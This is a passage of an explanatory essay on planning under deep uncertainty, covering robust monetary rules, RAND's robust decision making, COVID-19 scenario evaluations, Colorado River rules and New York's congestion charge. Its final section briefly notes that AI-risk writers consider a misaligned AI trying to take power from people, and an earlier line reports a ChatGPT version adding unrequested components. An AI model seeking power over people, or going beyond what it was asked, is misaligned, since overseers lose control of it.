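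The prescriptions may also have succeeded for less encouraging reasons. The teams could request experiments showing an intervention's effect before making their final choice, so they were partly testing their plans on the society itself. The scoring was also lenient in places. According to Naugle and colleagues, some questions tested only whether an action moved the result in the desired direction. Questions also differed between societies, so the scores do not show that the city was easier to improve than the other societies.

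More data did not reliably help. A third team repeated the first explanation test, first with the limited data the other teams had collected and then with everything the simulations had produced. For the hurricane, the share of causal links it found rose from about 15 percent to 26 percent. For the society with elections, the share fell to 2 percent, from between 3 and 5 percent. Naugle and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of data and any of the scores, though with so few teams and societies they could easily have missed one.

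The Chicago team's account suggests that data was not enough because its members often did not know what existed in a society, and so did not know what to ask about. They expected to find features that seemed fundamental to human behavior, and overlooked others, such as hunger, because those seemed too obvious. They also assumed that data with familiar labels had familiar causes, and were often wrong. A modeller who lists the actors in a real city relies on the same kind of background knowledge. That knowledge should be more reliable for a real city, but the modeller has no answer key to show what the list is missing.

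Using several approaches helped more than any single technique. Graziul and colleagues divided their team into groups with competing methods and, at one stage, enlisted an online community of programmers. Together, the groups and programmers found parts of the causal structure that single methods had missed, and they could sometimes make sound predictions from incomplete knowledge. However, the team's final map included fewer than half of the city's variables.

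## Plans chosen to hold up across many models

The researchers studying DARPA's artificial societies could not tell which causal map was right, and planners in real societies rarely can either. Economists and policy analysts faced this problem long before roboticists did. They tested plans in several conflicting models and looked for a plan that did acceptably in all of them.

### Uncertainty about what an instrument does

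The earliest result needs only one model. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a government that does not know exactly how strongly its own action will work. In a simple version, the outcome is

$$y = a\,x + u$$

where x is the size of the action, a is its effect per unit, and u is everything else that influences the outcome. The government wants y to be close to a target y*, and its penalty is the square of the miss. If a has mean ā and variance σ_a², and u averages zero and is independent of a, the expected penalty is

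$$(\bar a x - y^{*})^{2} + \sigma_a^{2}x^{2} + \sigma_u^{2}$$

and the action that minimizes it is

$$x^{*} = \frac{\bar a\,y^{*}}{\bar a^{2}+\sigma_a^{2}}.$$

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points, and each one-point increase in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point on average. If the bank is sure of that effect, it should raise the rate by 4 points. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.25, the best increase is 3.2 points, and if the standard deviation is 0.5, it is only 2. The bank aims short of its target when it is unsure because a larger rate increase also magnifies the result of any error about the effect.

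The variance of u does not appear in the formula for x*, so uncertainty about outside events is no reason to do less. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), a Bank of England study, found the same pattern in a five-equation model of the British economy. According to the Banque de France, Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared the principle to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength.

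Uncertainty does not always favour caution. In Fujinami and colleagues' control example, the safer controller was the stronger one. Brainard's result also concerns an uncertain parameter in a model whose form the government trusts, but economists disagree about the form.

### Interest-rate rules and rival models

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, studied rules that a central bank could follow to set its short-term interest rate:

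$$i_t = \rho\, i_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\bar\pi_t + \alpha\,\bar\pi_t + \beta\, y_t$$

Here i is the interest rate, π̄ is average inflation over the last four quarters, and y is the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. The bank chooses ρ, α and β. A high ρ keeps the rate close to its previous value, while α and β set how strongly the rate responds to inflation and the output gap.

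They tested such rules in three models of the US economy. In the first, inflation and output depend on what people expect the bank to do. In the second, inflation and output depend only on the past. The third mixes the two. The models therefore differ in their causal links as well as their numbers. In particular, people anticipate the rule and respond to it in the first and third models, but not in the second.

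The score to be minimized is

$$L = \mathrm{Var}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(y) + \varphi\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta i),$$

a weighted sum of the variances of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate. The table uses λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. It shows how far each rule's score exceeds the best achievable in each model, which is a form of regret. For scale, Levin and Williams calculate that the score for the 1970s was about 125 percent worse than for the 1990s.

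| Rule chosen for | ρ | α | β | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Mixed model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Best average over all three | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Best worst score over all three | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

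The rule tuned to the forward-looking model is unstable in the backward-looking one. With ρ above 1, a small rise in the interest rate leads to larger rises later unless inflation or output falls. People who look ahead cut their spending at once, so the bank never has to carry out the later rises. If nobody looks ahead, the bank does carry them out, they overshoot, and the swings grow without limit.

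The rule with the best average across the three models performs tolerably in all of them. It does 22, 5 and 11 percentage points worse than the rule tuned to each model. Choosing the rule with the best average is the objective of domain randomization with three equally likely worlds, where each world is a whole model.

Choosing the rule whose worst score is lowest works less well. Scores in the mixed model are high under any rule, so that model dominates the choice. Compared with the best-average rule, this one improves the mixed model's score from 22.5 to 21.5 but worsens the backward-looking model's from 12.7 to 21.5. Its coefficients match those of the rule tuned to the mixed model to one decimal place, yet the two rules' results differ greatly in the backward-looking model, at 89 and 581 percent. That model is close to instability near those coefficients, so tiny differences in them have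 large effects.

Randomizing the parameters of a single model would not have revealed any of this. Levin and Williams cite Marc Giannoni, who searched for rules that are robust to uncertainty about the forward-looking model's parameters. His rules relied even more heavily on the previous interest rate, and that reliance causes instability in the backward-looking model, so preparing for parametric uncertainty made the structural problem worse. Levin and Williams suspect that other methods built around one main model, possibly including Hansen and Sargent's, share this weakness.

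### When a compromise exists

Whether any rule can do well in all the models depends on their fault tolerance, a term Levin and Williams borrow from engineering. To measure it, they move one of the rule's three numbers away from its best value in a given model and see how quickly the score worsens. If the score worsens slowly in every model, a compromise value will do nearly as well as each model's best value. If only one model is sensitive, the compromise should stay close to that model's best value. If two models are sensitive and favour very different values, no good compromise exists.

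The last case occurs when the bank cares only about inflation and steady interest rates, so that λ is 0. With φ at 0.5, even the best-average rule is 127, 61 and 38 percent worse than the best achievable in the three models. In the backward-looking model, the bank can influence inflation only through output, so it must respond strongly to the output gap. In the other two, inflation depends heavily on expectations, and a strong response to output does harm. The city's planners therefore cannot assume that a robust plan exists, and whether one does can depend on which goals they count.

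Levin and Williams made the rule more complicated by doubling the number of coefficients to six, but found only trivial gains in almost every case where λ was above zero, because fine adjustments that suit one model rarely suit another. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) had similarly found, using four other models, that simple rules tuned to one model also worked well in the others, while complicated rules typically did poorly outside the model they were tuned to. However, people in all four models look ahead, and some of the simple rules that worked well in them are unstable in the backward-looking model.

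Levin and Williams also tested the best-average rule in five models they had not used to choose it. With the same goals as in the table, it was between 5 and 52 percent worse than the best achievable. They call such results reasonable but not stellar. This test resembles trying a robot's policy in an unfamiliar simulator, and it provides better evidence than the scores in the original three models.

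Economists built all eight models, so the models may share omissions. For example, the equations of the three main models do not include banks that can fail, so averaging over these models offers no specific protection against a banking crisis. Levin and Williams also assume that the central bank does not update its beliefs about which model is right, and they leave learning for future work.

### Robust decision making

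Many planners have neither the decades of data nor the few well-developed models that a central bank has. Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision making for such planners in the 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform decisions about future wars.

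*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes the method in detail. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely different values are, or how to judge the results.

1. List the uncertainties outside the planners' control, the options available to them, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. Analysts often call this framework XLRM, after the exogenous uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures.
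2. Build a simulator and run each option in hundreds to millions of futures. A future is one combination of uncertain values and relationships.
3. Calculate each option's regret in each future, on each measure.
4. Search for the conditions under which the most promising option fails.
5. Change the option or add a trigger for switching to something else, and repeat.
6. When no further improvement is possible, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different choice.

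In symbols, the regret of option j in future f on measure m is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_m(j,f)=\max_{j'}\big[\mathrm{Performance}_m(j',f)\big]-\mathrm{Performance}_m(j,f)$$

where j′ runs over all the options. Keeping the measures separate lets people with different values use the same set of runs. In the city, shopkeepers could look at the number of visitors and the treasurer at revenue.

### Three plans and four futures

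An invented example shows why the choice of criterion matters. The city is comparing three plans: charging drivers across the whole centre from the start, charging them in one district first, and raising prices in its own car parks, which nobody can challenge in court. The figures are net benefits in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Most drivers pay | Many evade | Court cancels the charge | Free parking opens nearby | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
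|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole centre | 100 | 60 | -20 | 40 | **45** | -20 | 50 |
| One district first | 70 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 42.5 | 15 | **30** |
| Dearer parking | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | **30** | 70 |

Charging the whole centre has the best average result if the four futures are equally likely. Raising parking prices has the best worst-case result. Starting with one district has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 30 million behind the best plan for whichever future occurs.

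The planners have not needed a probability for the court case so far. They can bring one in at the end by asking how likely cancellation must be to change the decision. If the other three futures are equally likely, charging the whole centre has the best average result when the chance of cancellation is below 30 percent. Starting with one district is best between 30 and about 59 percent, and more expensive parking is best above that. Two planners who put the chance at 10 and 25 percent can therefore agree on a plan, while two who put it at 10 and 40 percent know that their disagreement affects the choice.

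A trigger can improve the plan. Suppose the city starts with one district and, once the deadline for lawsuits has passed, extends the charge if most drivers are paying or enforcement is keeping up. If this raises the results in the first two futures to 90 and 55 and leaves the others unchanged, the average becomes 48.75 and the largest regret falls to 15. The revised plan beats charging the whole centre on both measures because the city gets the warning before it makes its largest investment.

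### A plan that survived most of its tests

Lempert and colleagues tried their method on a much larger problem, how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the 21st century. Their simulator divided the world into a rich North and a poorer South. The main choice was how aggressively to reduce pollution per unit of output. They judged success by four measures, which weighted the environment and the two regions differently.

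The analysis began with 16 fixed plans. Each added 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points a year to the rate at which pollution per unit of output fell in each region. Every plan failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. Mild plans did too little in futures where growth was highly polluting, and ambitious plans wasted money in futures where the problem would have eased without them.

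One mild plan had little or no regret in three futures modelled on another research group's well-known scenarios, but slight changes to the assumptions behind one scenario made the plan fail. A planner who had tested only those three futures would have missed this.

The next plans set targets for 2010 and adjusted the effort each year to meet them. The strictest target required cleaner production to keep pace with economic growth. A computer search found that this plan failed worst when cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, because meeting the target then wrecked the South's economy. So Lempert and colleagues added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target whenever a region's yearly costs exceeded 1 percent of its output.

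They then drew 5,000 random futures and kept the 2,278 with plausible population sizes. The safety-valve plan had high regret in only 51. In those futures, the best alternative was a plan with looser targets that were enforced at any cost. To compare the two, they calculated each plan's expected regret as

$$\bar R_j = \frac{N_S R_{j,S} + w\,N_F R_{j,F}}{N_S + w\,N_F}$$

where N_S is 2,227, the number of futures in which the safety valve works, N_F is the 51 in which it fails, R is plan j's average regret in each group, and w is how many times likelier each failing future is than each of the others. The alternative came out ahead only if w was nearly 10. That corresponds to a combined probability of about 19 percent for the failing futures, compared with 2 percent if all 2,278 were equally likely.

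Finally, eight RAND colleagues suggested surprises that might defeat the plan: a technological leap, a global epidemic, and future generations that do not care about nature. These surprises changed relationships inside the model, so the team had to rewrite parts of the simulator. Allowing for the technological leap halved the threshold for w to about 5, but the plan still seemed a reasonable choice. Lempert and colleagues concede that with more time, or more extensive changes to the model, their advisers could have found surprises that cast doubt on it. They offer the exercise as a demonstration of the method and do not recommend the plan to governments.

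### Describing failures in a form people can use

A list of 51 futures in which a plan fails is hard to discuss in a meeting. Scenario discovery uses statistics to reduce such a list to a few simple conditions. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed plan misses its goals.

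For example, suppose the city's charge loses money in 100 of 1,000 simulated futures. An algorithm might find that 80 of those failures are among the 90 futures in which fewer than 70 percent of drivers pay and the agency takes more than 300 days to decide. These two conditions capture 80 percent of the failures, and 89 percent of the futures that meet them are failures. Adding conditions could make the description more precise but harder to remember. Officials could also monitor the two conditions, since both are visible before the money runs out.

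Analysts have since used robust decision making in real planning, particularly for water systems such as the Colorado River. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes applications to water and climate policy. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

### Comparison with domain randomization

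Domain randomization requires probabilities before training starts. In robust decision making, analysts put off assigning them, and may not need them at all if one plan does well in almost every future. The number of failures still depends on how the analysts sampled the futures, so a count such as "51 of 2,278" is not a probability.

People also play a larger part in robust decision making than in robot training. A training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers to raise a score, and engineers may learn of a weakness only when the robot drops the cube. In robust decision making, analysts look at the failures, ask whether they are believable, and invent options that were not on the original list, such as the safety valve. This process is slower and limits the search to plans that people can describe.

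A plan with triggers adapts to new evidence, as a memory-based policy does, but its rules for adapting are explicit. Officials need to agree in advance on which signs to look for, whereas nobody specified them for the robot hand. This makes the plan easier to debate and to hold officials to, but also easier to exploit. If drivers know that the city will drop the charge should fewer than 70 percent pay in the first six months, opponents have a reason to organize a six-month boycott.

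### Who chooses the futures and the options

Critics object that analysts choose which futures to consider. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the informal selection of "plausible" scenarios among the weaknesses of robust decision making. It also warns that assumptions shared by every model go undetected.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main danger is considering too narrow a set of futures. They advise including doubtful futures and removing them later if they turn out both to matter and to be impossible. An absurd assumption can ruin a prediction but may only waste some time in a stress test. This advice works well for ranges of values, which are easy to widen. It doesn't help with an actor whom nobody has listed, and a planner who takes every far-fetched future seriously may end up rejecting every useful plan.

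A plan's regret also depends on which other plans it is compared with. Suppose somebody proposes extending the city's charge to the whole region, which would earn 150 million if most drivers paid and lose 50 million in each of the other futures. Its average is zero, and no criterion in the table would select it. But it raises the best achievable result if most drivers pay from 100 million to 150 million. The largest regret of starting with one district then rises from 30 million to 80 million, while that of charging the whole centre stays at 50 million, so charging the whole centre replaces starting with one district as the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

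Lempert and colleagues accept that judgements of robustness depend on the alternatives being compared, and treat this as a reason to keep looking for new ones. They use regret mainly to find weaknesses in plans, and leave the final decision to people who can see the whole pattern of results. This answers the objection if planners examine that pattern, but is less convincing if they simply pick the plan with the lowest regret score.

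### Language models as a source of futures

Both objections concern what people fail to think of, so several recent projects have asked language models for suggestions. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) proposes using them to generate hypothetical scenarios, suggest rules of behaviour for simulated people, and imitate the viewpoints of different interest groups. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels of experts. In robotics, *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) asked practitioners to judge uncertainties that language models had identified for particular robots, and reports that the practitioners found the example scenarios interesting.

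Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to build working simulators from plain-language descriptions of two planning problems. ChatGPT listed the uncertainties, options and goals, described each problem from the viewpoints of two interested parties, combined these into one model, and wrote the code. One problem concerned a town whose industry pollutes a lake, and the other a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market.

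With a full description, the language model needed fewer than one correction on average to produce a list that matched the researchers' own. With a brief description of the electricity market, its first list contained none of the eight deeply uncertain quantities, and it needed an average of 4.5 corrections to get everything right. The code also had errors. In one run on the lake problem, the program miscalculated the pollution level beyond which the lake cannot recover, which is the most important number in the model. Tests exposed the mistake, and the language model fixed it when told about it.

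This could make it much easier to build several rival models, as Levin and Williams recommend. It is weaker evidence that language models can find what planners have overlooked, because Pei and colleagues measured agreement with a description they already had. They themselves also named the two interested parties. When the language model suggested that some supposedly constant features of the electricity market might shift over the long term, they had it remove the suggestion. They avoided a slower version of ChatGPT partly because it kept adding unrequested components.

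Those choices made the experiment easier to score, but a city whose planners have forgotten the court needs the model to add things they didn't request. A fairer test would take a past case absent from the language model's training data, remove an important actor from the description, and count how often the model adds it back. Even then, a thousand futures generated by one model may not be independent, since simulated people based on the same model often share the same errors.

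## What happened to plans and projections made over ranges

Robust decision making, like domain randomization, tests plans in simulated futures. To check whether those futures included what actually happened, someone has to record them in advance and compare them with events later. A miss can be parametric, as when more people get vaccinated than the most optimistic scenario assumed, or structural, as when a new virus variant emerges that no scenario included.

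### Fourteen rounds of COVID-19 scenarios

The most thorough comparison of this kind concerns the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of research teams that has projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths since December 2020. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) checked the 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams ran their own models on the same four scenarios and projected 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

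The scenarios usually combined two uncertain quantities, each with a low and a high value. For example, a round might pair vaccination coverage of 70 or 80 percent with a variant that spreads more or less easily. The designers generally wanted the true value to fall between the low and high values. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 pairs of values, and the true value fell between them in 14 of those. Where a scenario set coverage week by week, they counted the pair as a success if the true value fell between the two in at least half the weeks.

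| Uncertain quantity | Pairs checked | Truth fell between them |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination coverage | 11 | 6 |
| How easily a variant spreads | 5 | 5 |
| How severe a variant is | 2 | 2 |
| How fast immunity fades | 1 | 1 |

All five misses concerned vaccination, the only quantity in the table that depends largely on people's decisions. Both values for coverage were too low in one round and too high in another.

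The comparison is a little unfair to the social side. A miss on vaccination coverage is easy to detect because official records show coverage week by week. Published estimates of how easily a variant spreads differ, and one estimate for the Delta variant was above the hub's range. But the modellers did have surveys of vaccine hesitancy to guide them. The closest equivalent to the share of drivers who pay the hypothetical city's charge is probably compliance with restrictions on daily life. Several early rounds varied compliance, but Howerton and colleagues could not find data detailed enough to check it.

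The teams also gave intervals that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time if the scenario came true. Howerton and colleagues focused on the scenarios and weeks closest to what happened, to separate errors in the models from errors in the scenarios. Even in those cases, the typical model's intervals contained the outcome far less often than that.

| Outcome | Inside the typical model's 95% interval | Inside the hub's combined 95% interval |
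|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospitalizations | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

The combined projection did better partly because it preserved the disagreement between models. Suppose one model projects 10,000 to 20,000 hospital admissions and another projects 40,000 to 50,000. Averaging the ends of the two intervals gives 25,000 to 35,000, a range that is unlikely under both models. The hub instead averaged the models' probabilities, which gives weight to both ranges, and from the fourth round onwards it left out the most extreme probabilities. This supports Levin and Williams's advice to use several rival models. But the combined intervals still missed the actual outcome about four times as often as they should have, so the models probably shared some errors.

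On a score that penalizes both misses and wide intervals, the hub's projections were 39 to 58 percent better than assuming that current numbers would continue. They were worse than a separate set of forecasts that looked only four weeks ahead and could use newer data. They also projected a rise in only 24 percent of the periods when numbers were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

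### What ended the scenarios

In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant not anticipated in the scenarios took over before the projection period ended, after a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16. Howerton and colleagues counted a variant as having taken over once it made up more than half of national infections, and they excluded the weeks after that, 79 out of 400, when they scored the models. The Omicron variant arrived so quickly that the hub cancelled another round before releasing it.

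These misses were structural, because no range for vaccination or the known variants would have included Omicron. After Omicron, the hub made the uncertainty about new variants parametric by adding to each round a hypothetical variant that could partly escape existing immunity. By the last round, it was using broad categories of variants.

Howerton and colleagues judge that no later variant invalidated these scenarios. Their judgment is weaker evidence because they had no data on how well the later variants escaped immunity, and so treated every such scenario as realistic. The first round of projections with a hypothetical variant performed poorly. The next three rounds anticipated later waves and their rough size, but not their timing.

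Projections were sometimes poor even when the ranges were right. The hub's worst results came during the Delta wave, although the transmissibility ranges in both rounds included most estimates for Delta, and one round also had the right range for vaccination. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people changing their behavior when cases fell in early summer. A planner who checked only whether the true values lay within the ranges would have had no warning of either.

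The hub's projections were much better for the first Omicron wave, once its modelers knew about the variant. Early data from South Africa helped them set the ranges, people's behavior stayed fairly stable, and the projections covered only about three months. These conditions would also help a social plan, but a planner cannot choose them.

Inaccurate projections can still help with a decision. The Delta rounds correctly projected that cases were likely to rise again, and two later rounds informed the September 2022 recommendation to offer updated boosters to a wide range of ages. For a decision about boosters, the difference between the scenarios with and without them matters more than the exact number of cases in either. Howerton and colleagues did not test whether decisions turned out better because of the projections.

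According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a report on a modelling workshop, the hub went on to release six scenarios in June 2023 that extended two years into the future, twice as long as any round in the evaluation.

### A tournament on social change

The pandemic gave modellers unusually good data about vaccination coverage. To test forecasts of a broader range of social quantities, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams of researchers to forecast monthly values for up to 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each main political party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast the 12 months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams received six more months of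 data and forecast the six months from November 2020.

The measure of error was

$$\text{error score}=\frac{\text{average miss of the forecast}}{\text{average month-to-month change in the past data}}$$

A team's score was its average forecast error divided by the amount the measure had usually moved in a month. An average error of 5 points on a measure that had usually moved by 2 points a month would give a score of 2.5. The social scientists' average score was above 1 for nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and eight in the second.

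That standard is harsh, because most of the past data came from before the pandemic. A fairer test is to compare the social scientists with simple statistical methods over the same period. Grossmann and colleagues used three: an average of past values, a random walk that starts from the latest value, and a straight-line trend. The social scientists beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament and five in the second. For polarization in the second tournament, the straight-line trend had about half the social scientists' error. Overall, they were no more accurate than the average forecast of 802 members of the public, although they did better on four measures, including life satisfaction.

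Newer information made forecasts more accurate. For the months from November 2020 to April 2021, teams that took part in both tournaments had an average error score of 2.54 for their spring forecasts and 1.99 for their autumn forecasts. The longer horizon of the spring forecasts does not fully explain this difference, because errors in the first tournament were larger in the first six months than in the last six, as many measures shifted sharply early in the pandemic and then moved back towards normal.

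Bias against African Americans was among the hardest measures to forecast in the first tournament but became much easier to forecast in the second. Grossmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that this reflects the change in racial awareness after the death of George Floyd. The data for the first tournament ended two months before his death.

Teams in the tournament gave a single number for each month, so it tests ranges only indirectly, through the knowledge planners would use to decide where to centre them. About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and they were less accurate than those that used past data. Simpler models beat complex ones, and teams that took more outside events into account were not significantly more accurate. For a range that only has to last a few months, planners would therefore do well to start from how much the quantity has moved in the past, and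 to be wary of narrowing the range because an expert has a theory.

Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that the teams were volunteers and were not paid for accuracy, so better-motivated forecasters might have done better. Teams with a member who had published on the subject were slightly more accurate, but teams that felt more confident were not.

### 400 futures for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states, as well as users in Mexico. The rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. In June 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, formally began preparing new rules. It used methods from the same family as robust decision making and prepared very thoroughly for uncertainty about water.

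The Bureau of Reclamation tested each proposed set of rules in 400 futures, each a sequence of river flows over several decades. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes five sources for these sequences.

| Source of the flows | Futures |
|---|---|
| Recorded flows from 1988 to 2023 | 36 |
| Climate-model projections | 64 |
| Past flows adjusted to become drier and more variable | 100 |
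| A reconstructed drought from the 16th century | 50 |
| Older climate projections, rearranged to follow ancient wet and dry spells | 150 |

Planners used an algorithm to choose the last 200 futures, whereas domain randomization would have drawn them at random. The algorithm compared the candidates on 13 statistics, such as the driest five years in a row, and kept adding the one that differed most from those already chosen. This fills gaps efficiently, but as in the RAND study, the share of futures in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail. Average flows in the final set range from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year, compared with 12.4 million since 2000. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) In at least half of the futures, the worst droughts lasting between two and 20 years are drier than any in more than a century of records.

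The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) treats the states' behavior much more simply, as a set of assumptions attached to each plan in its simulations. In the simulated version of the preferred plan, Arizona, California and Nevada share the first 1.5 million acre-feet of cuts in 2027 and 2028 as they had proposed. Larger or later cuts follow legal priority unless the parties agree otherwise. The four upstream states voluntarily contribute up to 200,000 acre-feet a year, depending on how much water there is. The Bureau of Reclamation also tested alternative assumptions about water demand in those states.

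Such cuts and contributions depend on politics as well as water. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona*, reported that the three downstream states' proposal needed votes by the Arizona legislature, which had already adjourned, and by the boards of California's main water contractors. Some of the proposed cuts also depended on federal money, and upstream states objected to parts of the deal.

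The seven states did not reach a long-term agreement in time for the draft plan in January 2026 or the final plan in July. The federal government had intended to adopt rules lasting about 20 years, but on August 21 it adopted a ten-year framework under which it will normally issue new rules every two years.

Nevada soon sued over the federal plan for the Colorado River, and Arizona asked to join the case in October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada's Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). The supplier that brings river water to Arizona's most populated areas also asked to join, while still trying to complete an agreement with California and Nevada that would last through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond to the lawsuit (Klepp, 2026,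 *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

The planners spent years consulting the states. They did not simulate negotiations, but they prepared for possible deadlock by analysing a plan designed to work without any new agreement, and later by shortening the period the rules would cover. This resembles the earlier suggestion that a city could prepare for unknown events by signing shorter contracts. Rules that expire sooner provide less predictability, which was one of the main things the new rules were supposed to provide.

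Nobody can yet tell how well the new rules will manage the water, because they do not apply until 2027. The agency says the older rules were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs from declining during the long drought, and both reservoirs fell to record lows in the summer of 2026. The new rules will therefore have to work in severe physical conditions while the states are still arguing about who must use less.

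### New York's congestion charge

New York has introduced a charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan, like the one in the hypothetical city's plan. A traffic model can estimate how drivers would respond to many different tolls, but each estimate assumes that the toll will exist. In New York, it was harder to predict whether there would be a toll than how drivers would respond to one.

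The first major interruption came on June 5, 2024, when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, indefinitely postponed the charge a few weeks before its planned start. It began in 2025. Uebelacker (2026) reports in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* that the $9 toll raised $500 million for trains and buses in the previous year.

Two suburban counties then challenged New York's congestion toll in court, arguing that it was discriminatory and restricted motorists' right to travel. A federal appeals court rejected their case in July 2026, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. The Trump administration has also been trying to stop the programme. New York's transportation agencies responded that the federal government cannot abandon cooperative agreements without justification, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop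 DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*.

The simulator for the hypothetical city represented the national agency's approval as a number of days. A modeller could widen the range of days to cover a long delay, and even Hochul's pause would fit if the model had a variable for the starting date. But a delay of any length can't represent an approval that the government later tries to take back. That requires a different model, in which permission can end at any time and the chance of losing it may change with an election.

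The dispute also shows how hard it is to represent an institution as a single player with fixed goals. Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reported on November 24 that a federal judge had rejected the administration's efforts to end the charge. Six days later, Meyer and Colon's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) reported that lawyers for the city's transit authority had pointed a judge to a federal transportation department press release that appeared to endorse congestion pricing, while the same administration was fighting New York's version in court.

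The charge has survived so far, perhaps more because of its lawyers and the wording of the agreements than because of any forecast. Its survival is therefore not evidence that planners foresaw these events, but it does suggest that a plan can survive events its model left out.

### Which cases become known

New York and the Colorado River are well documented partly because people are fighting over them. A charge that started on time and provoked no lawsuits would leave much less of a public record. Suppose 100 cities introduce a charge and ten have to abandon it because of something their planners never modelled. If reporters cover all ten failures and only ten of the 90 successes, half of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is 10 percent. These two cases can therefore show that political events outside a model matter, but not how often they do.

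The COVID-19 evaluation is less exposed to this problem because it includes every round that the hub published. But it covers only one disease in one country, and the seven interrupted rounds were not independent surprises, because only three variants, Alpha, Delta and Omicron, interrupted them. Many of the people who wrote the evaluation also took part in the hub. They point out that choosing the most realistic scenarios afterwards may have favoured the hub's projections over the four-week forecasts, which had no alternative scenarios to choose from.

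None of the four cases compares plans rehearsed over ranges with similar plans that were not. A convincing test would follow a group of cities from the start, record which ones used such methods, and compare how many plans met their goals with and without them. Without that comparison, a plan's success or failure doesn't show whether rehearsal helped, because the plan might have succeeded anyway or done even worse without it.

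The reason a particular projection missed is easier to find. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with assumptions that match what happened. The city's planners could do the same a year after introducing their charge, using the real share of drivers who paid and the real date of the agency's decision. If the simulated revenue then matched the real revenue, the error came from the original ranges or scenarios. If not, it probably came from the simulator's structure.

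## The dispute over rehearsal by AI planners

People chose the scenarios for COVID-19 and the Colorado River. An AI system could read more records, build more models and compare more plans than they did, so it might rehearse better. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much better, particularly if the AI has little experience of politics and organizations. Most of them consider a misaligned AI that tries to take power from people, but many of their arguments would apply equally to an AI planning a road charge.

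### Knowledge that comes from taking part

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that much of what an organization knows is tacit, or unwritten. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, whose similar cycle of practice and improvement took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. New knowledge about economic policy may require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

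Reed adds that most writing about a task is commentary or advice rather than a record of someone doing it. Learning from such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Computer code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself.

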